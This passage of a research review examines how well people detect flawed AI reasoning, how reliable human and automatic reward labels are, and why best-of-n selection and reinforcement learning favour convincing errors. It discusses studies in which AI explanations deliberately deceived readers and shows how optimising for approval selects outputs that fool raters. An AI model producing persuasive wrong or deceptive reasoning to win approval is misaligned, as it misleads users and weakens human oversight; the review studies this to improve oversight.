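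The full-trace condition differed in other ways. The other two conditions used GPT-5, which provides only summaries of its reasoning, so the researchers used a smaller OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, to get complete traces. They chose problems on which the two models scored equally, but the models' reasoning may still have differed in quality. The full-trace group also had to press a button to see the chatbot's answer. The comparison between the answer alone and the summary is cleaner, and it showed that the summary increased trust but left performance unchanged.

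Participants also rated their confidence in each answer. They were 5 to 7 points out of 100 more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. Neither form of reasoning reliably changed this gap, so reading the reasoning did little to help people notice when they were wrong.

People who said they did more to plan, monitor and evaluate their thinking when working with the chatbot overestimated their scores slightly more than others did.

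### Cognitive surrender

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

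Participants could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, built into the survey. On each puzzle, hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short rationale in both cases. In the first experiment, 238 people had access to the chatbot and 121 did not.

People with access to the chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. Across all puzzles, whether or not they consulted it, they answered 71.0% correctly when the chatbot was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. People without access answered 45.8% correctly. Access also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although half the chatbot's answers were wrong.

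Across the three experiments, when people consulted the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer, they adopted that answer 73.2% of the time, overrode it and answered correctly 19.7% of the time, and overrode it but still answered incorrectly 7.1% of the time.

Shaw and Nave count every adopted wrong answer as surrender, which probably overstates how often people stopped thinking. The chatbot gave the wrong answers that people tend to give on these puzzles, so some participants would have made the same mistake alone. Others may have read the rationale carefully and found it convincing. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence of harm because it compares people with and without the chatbot. Every chatbot answer also came with a rationale, so the experiments measure how often people follow explained advice but not how much the explanation contributes.

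The second experiment gave some participants 30 seconds per puzzle. Those who consulted the chatbot under this limit followed right advice 67.4% of the time and wrong advice 72.3% of the time. Without the limit, the figures were 80.3% and 74.6%. The difference between the groups in how well they told right advice from wrong was not statistically reliable, and neither group did it well.

The third experiment had a more hopeful result, as rewards and feedback made people better at separating good advice from bad. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and found out after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and followed slightly more of the right advice (92.2% against 87.6%). Calculated from these rates, d′, a measure of how well people tell right advice from wrong,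 was about 1.2 for this group and 0.3 for the control group. General suspicion of the chatbot would not explain the improvement, because it would have led people to follow less of the right advice too.

The experiment combined payment with feedback, so it cannot show which of them mattered. Feedback is harder to provide outside a laboratory because someone has to know the right answer. It also gave participants direct evidence that the chatbot made mistakes. Even with both payment and feedback, participants followed more than half of the wrong advice they received.

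### What makes wrong reasoning look right

The belief bias experiments suggest that readers are more forgiving of reasoning when they like its conclusion. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, found the same with AI reasoning about moral questions. They showed 800 people an everyday situation in words and a picture, followed by a chain of reasoning and a verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. They left some chains intact and damaged others by removing a step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. They counted a verdict as correct if it matched the majority view in an existing set of human judgements. The table shows the share of participants who said the reasoning contained an error.

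| Reasoning chain | Verdict matches the majority | Verdict opposes the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 4% | 27% |
| Missing step | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% |

People reported many more flaws when the verdict went against the majority view. Park and colleagues take this as a sign that people look less carefully at reasoning when they agree with the outcome. But participants also reported many more errors in intact chains in these cases. When the verdict matched the majority view, they were slightly better at telling intact chains from contradictory ones (d′ of 1.9, against 1.5 when it did not match) and from chains with missing steps (1.3 against 0.6).

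This looks like the shift in threshold that explains most belief bias in syllogisms. When people dislike a verdict, they become more willing to say the reasoning is wrong, but no better at finding the fault. Some of the 27% may not have been mistaken, though, because an intact chain of reasoning that leads to an unpopular verdict may contain a premise that people reasonably reject.

A confident tone had a smaller effect. The researchers used GPT-4 to add words such as "definitely" or "perhaps" to the chains while keeping their content the same. When the verdict opposed the majority, participants reported errors in 62.3% of neutral chains, 61.5% of hedged ones and 52.0% of confident ones. Their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system barely changed, so the experiment does little to support the paper's claim that a confident tone makes people rely on a model more.

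It also isn't clear that the confident tone hid errors. The averages for tone appear to include the intact chains, and the paper does not report false alarms by tone. Confident wording may have made readers less able to find flaws, or only less willing to report them.

Missing steps are especially worrying because readers notice them least and some models often leave steps out. The researchers used GPT-4 to check explanations by six models and found missing steps in 36% to 42% of those from the closed models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some of these steps may have been too obvious to need stating.

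Readers can also like a neat layout that doesn't help them check the reasoning. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) recruited 50 people through university classes and compared six formats for reasoning written by GPT-5, including a plain chain of steps, a plan followed by its execution, and a series of smaller subproblems. Every chain originally reached the right answer, and the researchers then planted a single error in some of them.

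| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms on sound chains | Planted errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Subproblems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |

Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer structured formats but verify plain ones better. The preference is weak, at 13 of 50 people (26%) versus 11 (22%). The false alarm rates also rest on few judgements, because each participant checked each format only once. Of 26 people, about 2 (7.7%) raised a false alarm with one format and about 5 (19.2%) with the other.

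The difference in locating errors is harder to dismiss, although the planted errors differed across formats and some may have been harder to find. A plan lays out the solution in advance, so a reader who approves of the plan may check its execution less closely. Subproblems do not seem to have this weakness. Readers raised the most false alarms with this format but still located nine in ten of the planted errors, so the participants who named it the best for finding mistakes were partly right.

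None of these experiments isolates the effect of length. Kim and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people favour longer and more detailed explanations, and suggest that training on human preferences has led models to give explanations by default. In the exam study, people accepted 64.5% of answers with a full trace and 58.5% with a summary, but most of the additional answers they accepted were right. In the logic study, people who read full traces scored lower, but those traces came from a different model. About a tenth of these readers found the traces a burden, and some asked the chatbot to shorten them.

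Links to sources can make an answer look well supported even if nobody opens them. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, adding links to a bare wrong answer raised people's rating of its justification from 2.8 to 3.9 out of 7, and their confidence in their own final answer also rose. Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link.

An explanation can also mislead people when it contains made-up facts. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 people judged news headlines with help from an AI that was sometimes deceptive. The AI's false verdicts misled people more when they came with explanations, and deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones. Honest explanations may have been less persuasive partly because they often confirm what people already think, which leaves less room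 for beliefs to change.

People found deceptive explanations less credible when the conclusions did not follow from the premises, so the researchers recommend teaching people to recognise invalid arguments. That would not help them spot false premises. One explanation in the study supported a false headline about Planned Parenthood, an American provider of reproductive healthcare, by describing a nationwide bus tour. Readers can judge whether the tour would prove the headline, but they cannot tell from the argument whether it took place. If a model invents premises that do support its conclusion, readers will find no flaw in the logic.

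This may explain a difference between two of the studies. Shaw and Nave found that people who scored higher on a test of fluid intelligence were better at resisting the chatbot's wrong answers. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), an earlier and larger version of the headline study, people who did well on puzzles similar to Shaw and Nave's were not reliably better protected from deceptive explanations. People can solve the bat-and-ball puzzle by thinking hard, but thinking hard isn't enough to establish whether a news event happened.

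The earlier version also included trivia, and one of its trivia examples is mislabeled. It lists the statement "The black box in a plane is black" as true. It then presents an explanation as deceptive, although the explanation correctly says that the box is bright orange to make it easier to see after a crash. The mistake may be confined to that example, and the published version reports only on headlines.

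### What leads people to reject wrong answers

Links made people less likely to accept wrong answers, even though they made those answers look better justified. Adding links to an answer with no explanation lowered agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% and raised agreement with right ones from 67.2% to 73.4%. The effect was smaller when Kim and colleagues added links to an answer that already had an explanation. Agreement with wrong answers then fell from 82.8% to 76.9%, and agreement with right ones rose from 78.2% to 79.9%.

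The links probably helped because some people read them. When Theta's answer was wrong, participants who opened at least one link got the question right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them and 19.5% for those who had no links. More careful people may be more likely to open links, but 45 participants also wrote that they went against Theta's answer when the sources contradicted it.

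These sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, unlike many chatbot links, but most people who opened them still ended up with the wrong answer. Adding an explanation undid much of the sources' benefit, and agreement with wrong answers went back up from 68.2% to 76.9%. Perhaps a good explanation makes checking the sources seem unnecessary, but people opened links only slightly less often when there was an explanation, and that difference was not statistically reliable.

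People were also less likely to agree with Theta's wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. They agreed 69.7% of the time in those cases, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which make the share about half.

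The researchers did not assign contradictions at random, so the three questions may have differed from the others in other ways. The 69.7% may be the more striking number, because the explanations were short and took no special knowledge to follow, yet most people accepted answers that the explanations disproved. A contradiction helps only readers who notice it, so the researchers suggest software that finds and highlights contradictions.

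Links, contradictions and opposing arguments give readers a reason to doubt the answer, while a one-sided explanation usually doesn't. The evidence is strongest for links, because the experiment was fairly large and assigned them at random. It is weaker for contradictions, which appeared in only three explanations, and for opposing arguments, where it comes from one group of 25 people.

### How far the results carry

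Most participants in these seven studies were members of the public doing short tasks for small payments. Kim and colleagues' participants typically spent 50 to 90 seconds on a question. They may also have taken less care than people do when the answer matters to them. In an earlier part of the same project, 16 people thought aloud while a researcher watched, and opened sources far more often than the online participants (63.8% against 25.8%). Paid experts with more time might do better, but none of these studies tested them.

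In five of the seven studies, the researchers also created the errors themselves, either by asking a model to defend a wrong answer or by introducing errors into sound reasoning. Only the exam and logic studies used mistakes that models had made on their own. These may be harder to find, particularly if they are subtle or run through the whole argument.

The models in these studies are also old by now. The main study used GPT-3, several others used versions of GPT-4, and the newest model in any of them was GPT-5, from August 2025. Newer models make fewer mistakes on questions like these, and the remaining mistakes may be harder for a lay reader to find.

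How much readers help also depends on the share of wrong answers. Most of these studies set it at half, which makes readers look more useful than they would be with a better model. In the exam study, people with the full trace accepted 76% of right answers and 55% of wrong ones. Suppose they read 100 answers from a model that is right 95% of the time. They would accept about 72 right answers and 3 wrong ones, and reject about 23 right ones. About 96% of the answers they accepted would be right, only one point more than if they had accepted everything.

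In one respect, though, the experiments were easier on readers than training would be. Training on human approval would favor wrong reasoning that had convinced earlier readers, but none of the researchers selected their wrong examples this way.

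## How reliable are the human labels that reward models learn from?

People who label reasoning for reward models work under better conditions than the participants in most studies of AI explanations. Researchers test them first, drop those who do badly and often show them the right answer. These labellers agree closely about where the first error in a wrong solution is, but much less about whether a solution with a right answer contains a bad step. Their labels matter most for solutions with right answers, because a program can already catch the wrong answers.

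### Marking the first mistake

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues collected step labels for solutions to grade-school word problems. Each annotator saw a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake. The instructions defined such a step as one that contains an incorrect statement, or that someone would have to undo to reach the right solution. Steps before the mark counted as correct, and the marked step and all later ones as incorrect, so one mark on a six-step solution produced six labels.

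To choose annotators, the researchers gave 91 candidates four solutions on which three of the researchers agreed about the first mistake, and accepted the 21 people who got at least three right. For a fifth of the problems, two people labelled each solution, and the researchers dropped four annotators who agreed with their partners less than 75% of the time. That removed about a fifth of the data and left 1,560 solutions with 9,856 step labels. The remaining annotators agreed about the first mistake 92% of the time, but this figure is slightly inflated because the researchers measured it on the same solutions they had used to decide whom to drop.

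When annotators checked solutions with right final answers, two people gave the same verdict 87% of the time. That sounds almost as good, but most of these solutions were fine, so two people who approved nearly everything would agree about as often without reading closely. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each person gave verdicts at random but at their usual rates. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. It was 0.915 for finding the first mistake and 0.34 for judging solutions with right answers, where chance would have produced about 80% agreement.

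Uesato and colleagues think the difference arises because mistakes are usually clear-cut in solutions with wrong final answers but can be subtle in solutions with right ones. In one problem, Sam wants to sell 120 crates of bread and sells 20, 15, 12 and 18, for a total of 65. The model added these up as 55 and wrote 120 − 55 = 65. It then treated the 65 as the number of crates sold and concluded, correctly, that Sam was 55 short. Both subtractions are correct, so a reader who checked only the arithmetic on each line could easily approve them.

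Annotators also flagged correct solutions as wrong. The researchers printed five randomly chosen flagged solutions and considered one of them correct. The annotator had rejected it because of a blank line before the answer.

These disagreements affect the study's best-known result. In its best system, 3.4% of the solutions with right answers contained a reasoning error, compared with 14.0% in the best earlier work. The 3.4% is an average over annotators. Of these solutions, 6.8% were flagged by at least one annotator and none by both. The true rate could be lower than 3.4% if most of the flags were false alarms, or higher if both annotators missed the same errors.

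Comparisons within the study are safer because the same pool of annotators judged every model. The error rate was 12.4% for the best model trained directly on whether its final answers were right, and 3.8% for the best one trained with step labels. But a reward model could learn much of the information in step labels from final-answer labels alone. One trained this way agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, more often than with the final-answer labels it had learned from (77%). The researchers warn that this may be specific to mathematics.

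### How OpenAI built PRM800K

Lightman and colleagues collected far more labels in 2023. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels for the steps of 75,000 solutions that GPT-4 wrote to 12,000 competition mathematics problems. Labellers gave each step one of three labels:

- Positive, if it was correct, reasonable, easy to verify and brought the solution closer.
- Neutral, if it met the same standard but made no progress.
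- Negative, if it was anything else.

That is how the labelling instructions define neutral, but the main text of the paper describes it as a label for ambiguous steps, including ones that are "subtly misleading". The final reward model counted neutral steps as correct, so if labellers followed the looser description, the model learned to accept some steps that they had found misleading. Counting neutral steps as wrong made little difference, though, lowering the share of test problems for which the reward model picked a right answer from 78.2% to 77.4%.

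For most of the project, labellers stopped at the first negative step. This kept labelling costs down and made the comparison with outcome labels fairer, because the step labels then added only the location of the first mistake. It also made the data depend heavily on that one judgement. If a labeller misses the first mistake, that step is recorded as good, and so are the steps after it until the labeller marks one as negative.

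Labellers first had to score at least 75% on a 30-question test, for which Lightman and colleagues had decided which steps one could reasonably mark as incorrect. The researchers then slipped 10 to 20 test problems into each round of labelling. They used the results to remove people whose work had deteriorated and to write training material about common mistakes. These checks set a minimum standard, but the researchers do not report how accurate the labellers were on average or how often two of them agreed.

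The researchers collected 1,085,590 labels and excluded about a quarter of them from the reward model's training. They discarded labels from test questions and from tasks the labeller could not complete, but did not report how many of each. If people gave up more often on difficult solutions, the remaining labels would make labelling look easier than it was.

In each of ten rounds, the researchers generated many solutions to every problem, scored them with their current reward model, sent labellers the highest-scoring ones with wrong final answers, and retrained the reward model on the new labels. They called the selected solutions "convincing wrong-answer solutions" because the reward model rated them highly, though a person might not have found them convincing. Labels on these solutions are especially useful because the reward model must have overrated at least one step in each. In a simulation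 that used a large reward model instead of human labellers, choosing solutions in roughly this way achieved the same results with about 2.6 times fewer labels.

As a result, only 14% of the solutions in PRM800K end in a right answer. The labellers could see the right answer, so they usually knew that a solution contained a mistake and only had to find it. The annotators in the 2022 study agreed well on this task. They did poorly on right answers with faulty steps, and PRM800K provides much less evidence about those. It also doesn't cover questions with no known answer, where labellers would have to work out whether there is a mistake at all.

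### How one missed error lets a chain pass

The process reward model of Lightman and colleagues scores a chain by multiplying its step probabilities. The product is the probability that the whole chain is right, provided each step's probability assumes the earlier steps are right. In the invented examples below, one low probability is enough to give a chain a low score, but the method depends on the reward model assigning a low probability to the bad step.

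| Ten-step chain | Step scores | Chain score |
|---|---|---|
| Sound but unfamiliar | ten at 96% | 66% |
| Flawed, error spotted | nine at 98%, one at 20% | 17% |
| Flawed, error missed | nine at 98%, one at 95% | 79% |

If the reward model fails to detect an error in a chain of reasoning, it ranks that chain above a sound one. One bad step in ten makes the argument invalid, but the nine good steps keep its score high when the bad one looks normal.

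Lightman and colleagues give a real example in which a dog-walking problem leads to the equation 32*x* − 4*x*² = 12*x*. Subtracting 12*x* from both sides gives 20*x* − 4*x*² = 0, so *x* is 5 (the problem rules out zero). GPT-4 subtracted 12*x* on the left but not on the right, and wrote 20*x* − 4*x*² = 12*x*. It then subtracted 12*x* again and got *x* = 2. The reward model did not detect the mistake. Subtracting 12*x* was sensible, and every later line follows from the one before it, so only a reader who compares the faulty line with the previous one will notice the error.

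Lightman and colleagues also tried scoring a chain by its lowest step score. This worked about as well, getting 77.6% of problems right, compared with 78.2% when they multiplied the step scores. That rule also lets missed errors through. Multiplying has a slight bias against long solutions as well. If every step scores 98%, a ten-step chain scores 82% and a twenty-step chain scores 67%, so a solution can score lower because it shows more careful working.

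### What better answers do and do not show

The 78.2% comes from 500 held-out problems, with the reward model choosing among 1,860 solutions to each. On the 234 exam and competition questions, the process reward model's nine-point lead over the outcome reward model varied by subject. It was 18 points in calculus, 11 in chemistry, 9 in physics and 4 on the American Mathematics Competitions, or about three of the 84 problems there. The two reward models were also trained on different sets of solutions, and the outcome model's set was about ten times as large.

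Lightman and colleagues addressed this by training smaller reward models on identical solutions. Step labels still gave clearly better results, but the large process reward model supplied them because human labels would have cost too much. The experiment therefore supports labelling steps in general but does not test how well people do it.

All of these results measure whether the chosen solution has the right final answer. A reward model can improve on that measure and still be poor at finding errors, because it only has to rank one of the right solutions first. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a model that is better at choosing solutions is not necessarily better at finding errors. The researchers compared several reward models on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first error in a solution, and on choosing the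 best of eight solutions. The ProcessBench score combines the share of flawed solutions in which the model finds the first error with the share of sound solutions it passes.

| Reward model | Error-finding score | Right answer chosen from eight |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on raw automatic labels | 30.4 | 71.5% |
| Trained on corrected automatic labels | 57.4 | 75.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 76.1% |

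The bottom two models differ by 16 points at finding errors and by 0.2 points at picking right answers. Taking the most common of the eight answers, without a reward model, was right 75.8% of the time.

Right answers can also come with a lot of bad reasoning. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), experienced competitors graded proofs that AI models had written for competition problems. Three leading models got similar numbers of answers right on a set of problems with checkable answers. When they also had to give a valid proof, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell by 8% and o3's by almost 30%.

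Lightman and colleagues report gains that are good evidence that human step labels help a reward model choose better answers, at least in mathematics. But we can't tell from these gains whether the labellers caught the subtle errors. To find out, researchers would need to give labellers solutions with known, well-hidden mistakes and count how many they marked.

### Experts grading whole proofs

The nearest substitute is to have several experts grade the same proof. Dekoninck and colleagues recruited 13 judges who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stages of their country's selection for it. The judges labelled 5,062 proofs as correct or incorrect, usually with an official solution for comparison, and could decline a proof they found too difficult or convoluted. About a tenth of the proofs were graded by two judges, who agreed on 90.4% of them.

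Dekoninck and colleagues infer from this that each judge is wrong about 5% of the time. If each judge errs with probability *p*, independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$(1 - p)^2 + p^2 = 0.904$$

This gives *p* ≈ 0.05. But the assumption of independence is doubtful, because an error that one good judge overlooks, another will probably overlook too. When both miss it, they agree, and their agreement is counted as evidence that they are reliable. If five of every hundred proofs had a flaw that no judge would spot, the judges could still agree on about 90% of proofs, while each judge's real error rate would be close to 10%.

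There are two reasons to suspect that judges in this dataset sometimes missed the same errors. Most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, so this was the judges' typical mistake. After the first several hundred proofs, the judges also saw a list of possible problems with each proof, written by the AI model o4-mini. They said the list helped them find errors. Dekoninck and colleagues checked that the human verdicts had not moved closer to o4-mini's own, but two judges who rely on the same list may still miss the same errors.

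Experts agreed much less about research mathematics. For *IMProofBench*, Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians set problems in their own fields and grade AI-written proofs from 0 (no progress) to 3 (complete). Several people graded answers to 18 of the questions, which gave 144 pairs of grades. The two grades matched exactly in 56.2% of pairs and were within one point in 89.6%. Kappa was 0.40, which implies that chance alone would have produced an exact match in about 27% of pairs. By my rough calculation from the share of correct proofs, kappa for the Olympiad judges would be about 0.8, although they had only two grades to choose from.

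The graders agreed on whether the end result was correct in 93.7% of pairs, but on whether the logic was faulty in only 66.7%. That isn't far above the 56% agreement expected by chance if two people each flagged a random third of the proofs. Agreement was also low on calculation errors (70.4%) and on whether the proof cited invented facts (74.4%).

Some of the disagreements were false rejections. A second grader sometimes marked a proof as wrong because they didn't know that a result it cited existed and applied. The official grades come from the people who set the questions, who are less likely to make this mistake. It is also easy to accept a wrong proof, because the AI models' proofs were often good except for a single false claim, presented for instance as a "well-known result". A reader outside the specialism can't tell a real theorem from an invented one without looking it up. Different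 models sometimes took the same false shortcut, which could make it seem better supported than it was.

In *When LLMs Help*, Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026) found a similar pattern in student proofs. Three graduate and three undergraduate teaching assistants used a detailed marking scheme to grade 30 answers to a five-part problem, with one graduate and one undergraduate grading each answer. The two graders agreed on the grade for solution quality 86.7% of the time overall, but only 73% and 70% of the time on the third and fourth parts. Disagreements often arose because one grader had missed an error.

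Surveys of mathematicians left open whether experts disagree because they have different standards or because they overlook things. When graders have clear marking instructions, much of the disagreement seems to come from overlooking things, at least for competition and course problems. A second reader would then help, since one person often catches what the other missed, but errors that both miss would remain.

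### Do people recognise their own labels?

Most RLHF data consist of preferences between two replies, not marks on steps. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how firmly people hold such preferences by adapting an experiment on choice blindness, people's failure to notice when someone switches their choice. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies. After some choices, they saw the reply they had picked and explained why it was better. On four trials, the page instead showed the reply they had rejected, labeled as their choice.

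Participants failed to point out 91% of the 200 switches, and 39 of the 50 pointed out none. One person had chosen a reply explaining how Lucifer came to be associated with the planet Venus. When shown the other reply, which wrongly said Lucifer is a planet, they praised it as "specific and accurate".

The 91% figure overstates how many people adopted the opposite view. Only 21% of the explanations clearly drew on the reply the page showed. Another 34.5% drew on the reply the person had originally chosen, which suggests they remembered it, and 35.5% were too vague to classify. Some people may have noticed the switch without mentioning it. Wu also used AI models to sort the explanations, with some manual checking.

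The experiment shows that asking people to justify a label is a weak check on it, because they will often justify the opposite label too. It does not show that 91% of preference labels are wrong, since nobody switches the labels in ordinary data collection. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, which is a more direct sign of noise because guessing would give 50%.

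Developers may not notice such noise. When Wu reversed a random 10% of the labels in a training set, the reward model's accuracy on new pairs fell by less than one percentage point. The average difference between its scores for preferred and rejected replies was more sensitive. It halved once 16% of the labels were wrong for a small model, or 33% for a larger one. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs closest in quality nearly destroyed what the model learned, while reversing them on the 30% with the clearest difference did little harm. Wu argues that people are also most likely to miss a switch when the pairs are close, but the study's evidence for this comes from AI judges.

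The experiment used general chatbot replies, and people may have a better memory for a mathematical step they have checked than for a reply they mildly preferred. Nobody seems to have run the experiment with reasoning steps, though it would be easy to do.

### Labels from sampled continuations

If the right final answer is known, researchers can also label a step by having a model finish the solution from there several times. A soft label is the share of attempts that reach that answer, and a hard label marks the step as correct if at least one does.

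But this measures whether the model can still reach the right answer, not whether the step is right. *Athena* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example about two perfect squares that differ by 133. The partial solution wrongly factors 133 as 13 × 10. A strong model continuing from there got fractions, corrected the factors to 19 and 7, and reached the right answer. The hard rule would therefore count the false step as correct. A weaker model kept the wrong factors and failed.

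The opposite error occurs when a step is right but the model cannot finish the problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability *r*, the chance that a hard label from eight attempts comes out positive is

$$1 - (1 - r)^8$$

For *r* = 0.1, this is 57%. The rule gives the same result whether the step is wrong and the model recovers one time in ten, or the step is right and the problem is so hard that the model solves it one time in ten. More attempts raise the percentage equally in both cases, so they don't help separate them.

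Xie and colleagues compared hard labels with the human labels in part of PRM800K. The two matched for 61.0% to 66.5% of steps, depending on which of seven models wrote the continuations, and larger models did not do consistently better. Calling every step correct would have matched the human labels more often if the tested steps had the same mix as PRM800K as a whole, where people marked 73% of steps as correct.

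Wang and colleagues found higher agreement on 50 problems from the same dataset, at 78.2% with a weak model and 83.4% with a strong one. The two studies used different models and different samples of steps, and it is hard to tell which difference explains the gap. When Wang and colleagues kept only the steps on which the weak and strong models agreed, the match rate rose to 94.1%. Those three figures imply that the filter discarded about 30% of the steps. The discarded steps are probably harder to judge, so the 94.1% applies to an easier set. The filter also cannot remove labels that both models get wrong.

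Xie and colleagues tried to remove the false positives directly. They used another model to check each successful continuation and discounted those that explicitly corrected the step in question, which raised agreement with human labels to between 66.7% and 71.0%. They then retrained the reward model several times, replacing labels that differed sharply from its predictions.

On grade-school problems, a reward model trained on the raw labels found the first error in 33% of flawed solutions and passed 93% of sound ones. After both corrections, it found the first error in 66% of flawed solutions and passed 95% of sound ones. The original model mostly erred by approving flawed steps. For example, it gave a score of 89% to a step that treated 481 as a prime number, although 481 is 13 × 37. The corrected model gave that step 36%.

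### Human noise and automatic noise

Both studies treat the human labels as correct and count every mismatch as an error by the automatic method, but some mismatches must be human mistakes. If people were right about 90% of steps and the automatic labels about 70%, with independent errors, the two would agree on 66% of steps, close to the highest agreement Xie and colleagues found before they corrected the labels. Even then, the automatic labels would be wrong three times as often as the human ones. For mathematics at this level, screened people who can see the final answer are probably still the better source of labels, though nobody has measured both against a more reliable standard.

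Human and automatic labels also tend to be wrong about different steps. People tend to miss errors that look right, which are the errors that matter most once a model starts training on their approval. Automatic labels go wrong when a model can repair a bad step or cannot finish from a good one, and neither depends directly on how persuasive the step sounds. It would therefore make sense for a second person to check more carefully the steps on which the two labels disagree. However, this only works for problems with known answers, and developers mainly want human endorsement for problems without them.

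## Why does selecting for approval favour convincing errors?

Readers who approve a few wrong answers do limited harm when they judge one answer at a time, but the harm grows when a developer generates many answers and keeps the one readers like best. If readers approve some rare error more often than they approve the right answer, a large enough set of answers will eventually include that error, and the developer will select it. Reinforcement learning favours the same errors by making the model more likely to produce them.

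### One answer at a time

As an invented example, suppose that 55% of a model's outputs are right, and readers approve 80% of them. Another 40% are clumsy errors, and readers approve 30% of those. The last 5% are convincing errors, and readers approve 95% of those.

Bayes' rule gives the precision of the readers' verdicts:

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{pH}{pH + (1-p)F}$$

Here *p* is the share of outputs that are right, *H* is the share of right outputs that readers accept, and *F* is the false positive rate. Averaged over both kinds of error, *F* is about 37%. An accepted output is therefore right 72% of the time, compared with 55% for all outputs. Convincing errors make up 8% of the accepted outputs, so at this stage they look like a minor problem.

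A larger share of accepted answers are wrong on harder problems, so an answer that passes only after many attempts deserves less trust. If a checker accepts every right solution and 5% of wrong ones, about 5% of the accepted solutions are wrong when half of all attempts pass, but 47% are wrong when only one in ten passes. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives this pattern and reports that human experts found the same pattern when they rechecked solutions that an automatic verifier had accepted.

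### Keeping the best of n

Suppose a developer draws *n* outputs for each question, has enough readers rate them to measure each output's average approval exactly, and keeps the one with the highest average. Convincing errors outrank right answers, which outrank clumsy errors.

- A convincing error wins if the draw contains at least one. All *n* outputs avoid being convincing errors with probability 0.95ⁿ, so this happens with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ.
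- A clumsy error wins only if all *n* outputs are clumsy errors, which has probability 0.40ⁿ.
- A right answer wins in the remaining cases, with probability 0.95ⁿ − 0.40ⁿ.

Multiplying each probability by that group's approval rate and adding the results gives the average approval of the chosen output.

| Outputs drawn (*n*) | Chosen output is right | Chosen output is a convincing error | Average approval |
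|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 5% | 61% |
| 4 | 79% | 19% | 82% |
| 16 | 44% | 56% | 88% |
| 64 | 4% | 96% | 94% |

Selection helps at first because it removes the clumsy errors. Correctness peaks at *n* = 3, and from *n* = 12 the chosen output is right less often than one picked at random. Approval rises throughout, so a developer who tracks only approval sees steady improvement. Making convincing errors rarer delays the fall in correctness but does not prevent it. If only one output in a thousand were a convincing error, one would still be chosen half the time at about *n* = 690.

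*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) works through a similar example with five possible outputs of varying quality. The scorer gives its highest rating to the one it misjudges most, which makes up 0.5% of outputs and has a true quality of 0.10 out of 1. As *n* grows, the average true quality of the chosen output rises from 0.31 to 0.68 and then falls towards 0.10.

The collapse depends on ranking the outputs. If the developer instead picked at random among outputs that a single reader had accepted, correctness would level off at the 72% from Bayes' rule. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves the general formula:

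$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{a}{s}\left(1 - (1-s)^n\right)$$

where *s* is the share of outputs that the reader accepts and *a* is the share that are both accepted and right. Picking at random among outputs that most of a large group of readers approved would do better still, at 92%, because clumsy errors would no longer pass. Convincing errors take over only when the developer treats 95% approval as better than 80%.

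With ranking, correctness depends on the mix of right and wrong outputs at the very top. My example is an extreme case because all the top outputs are wrong. If one in ten of the right answers also had 95% approval, correctness would settle at about 52% instead of falling to zero.

Real scorers vary in how often their highest-scoring answer is right. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, Iyengar found that the answer with the highest combined verifier score was right 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% when choosing among answers that AI judges accepted. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the highest-scoring answer was right only about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% when using a single AI judge's verdict.

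### The same errors under reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The training then maximises the average reward minus 1/β times the KL divergence, a measure of how much the output probabilities have changed. A larger β means a weaker penalty and stronger optimisation. The ideal solution multiplies each output's original probability by an exponential of its reward:

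$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z}$$

Here π₀ is the original model, *r* is the reward for output *y* to prompt *x*, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Practical training algorithms only approximate this distribution.

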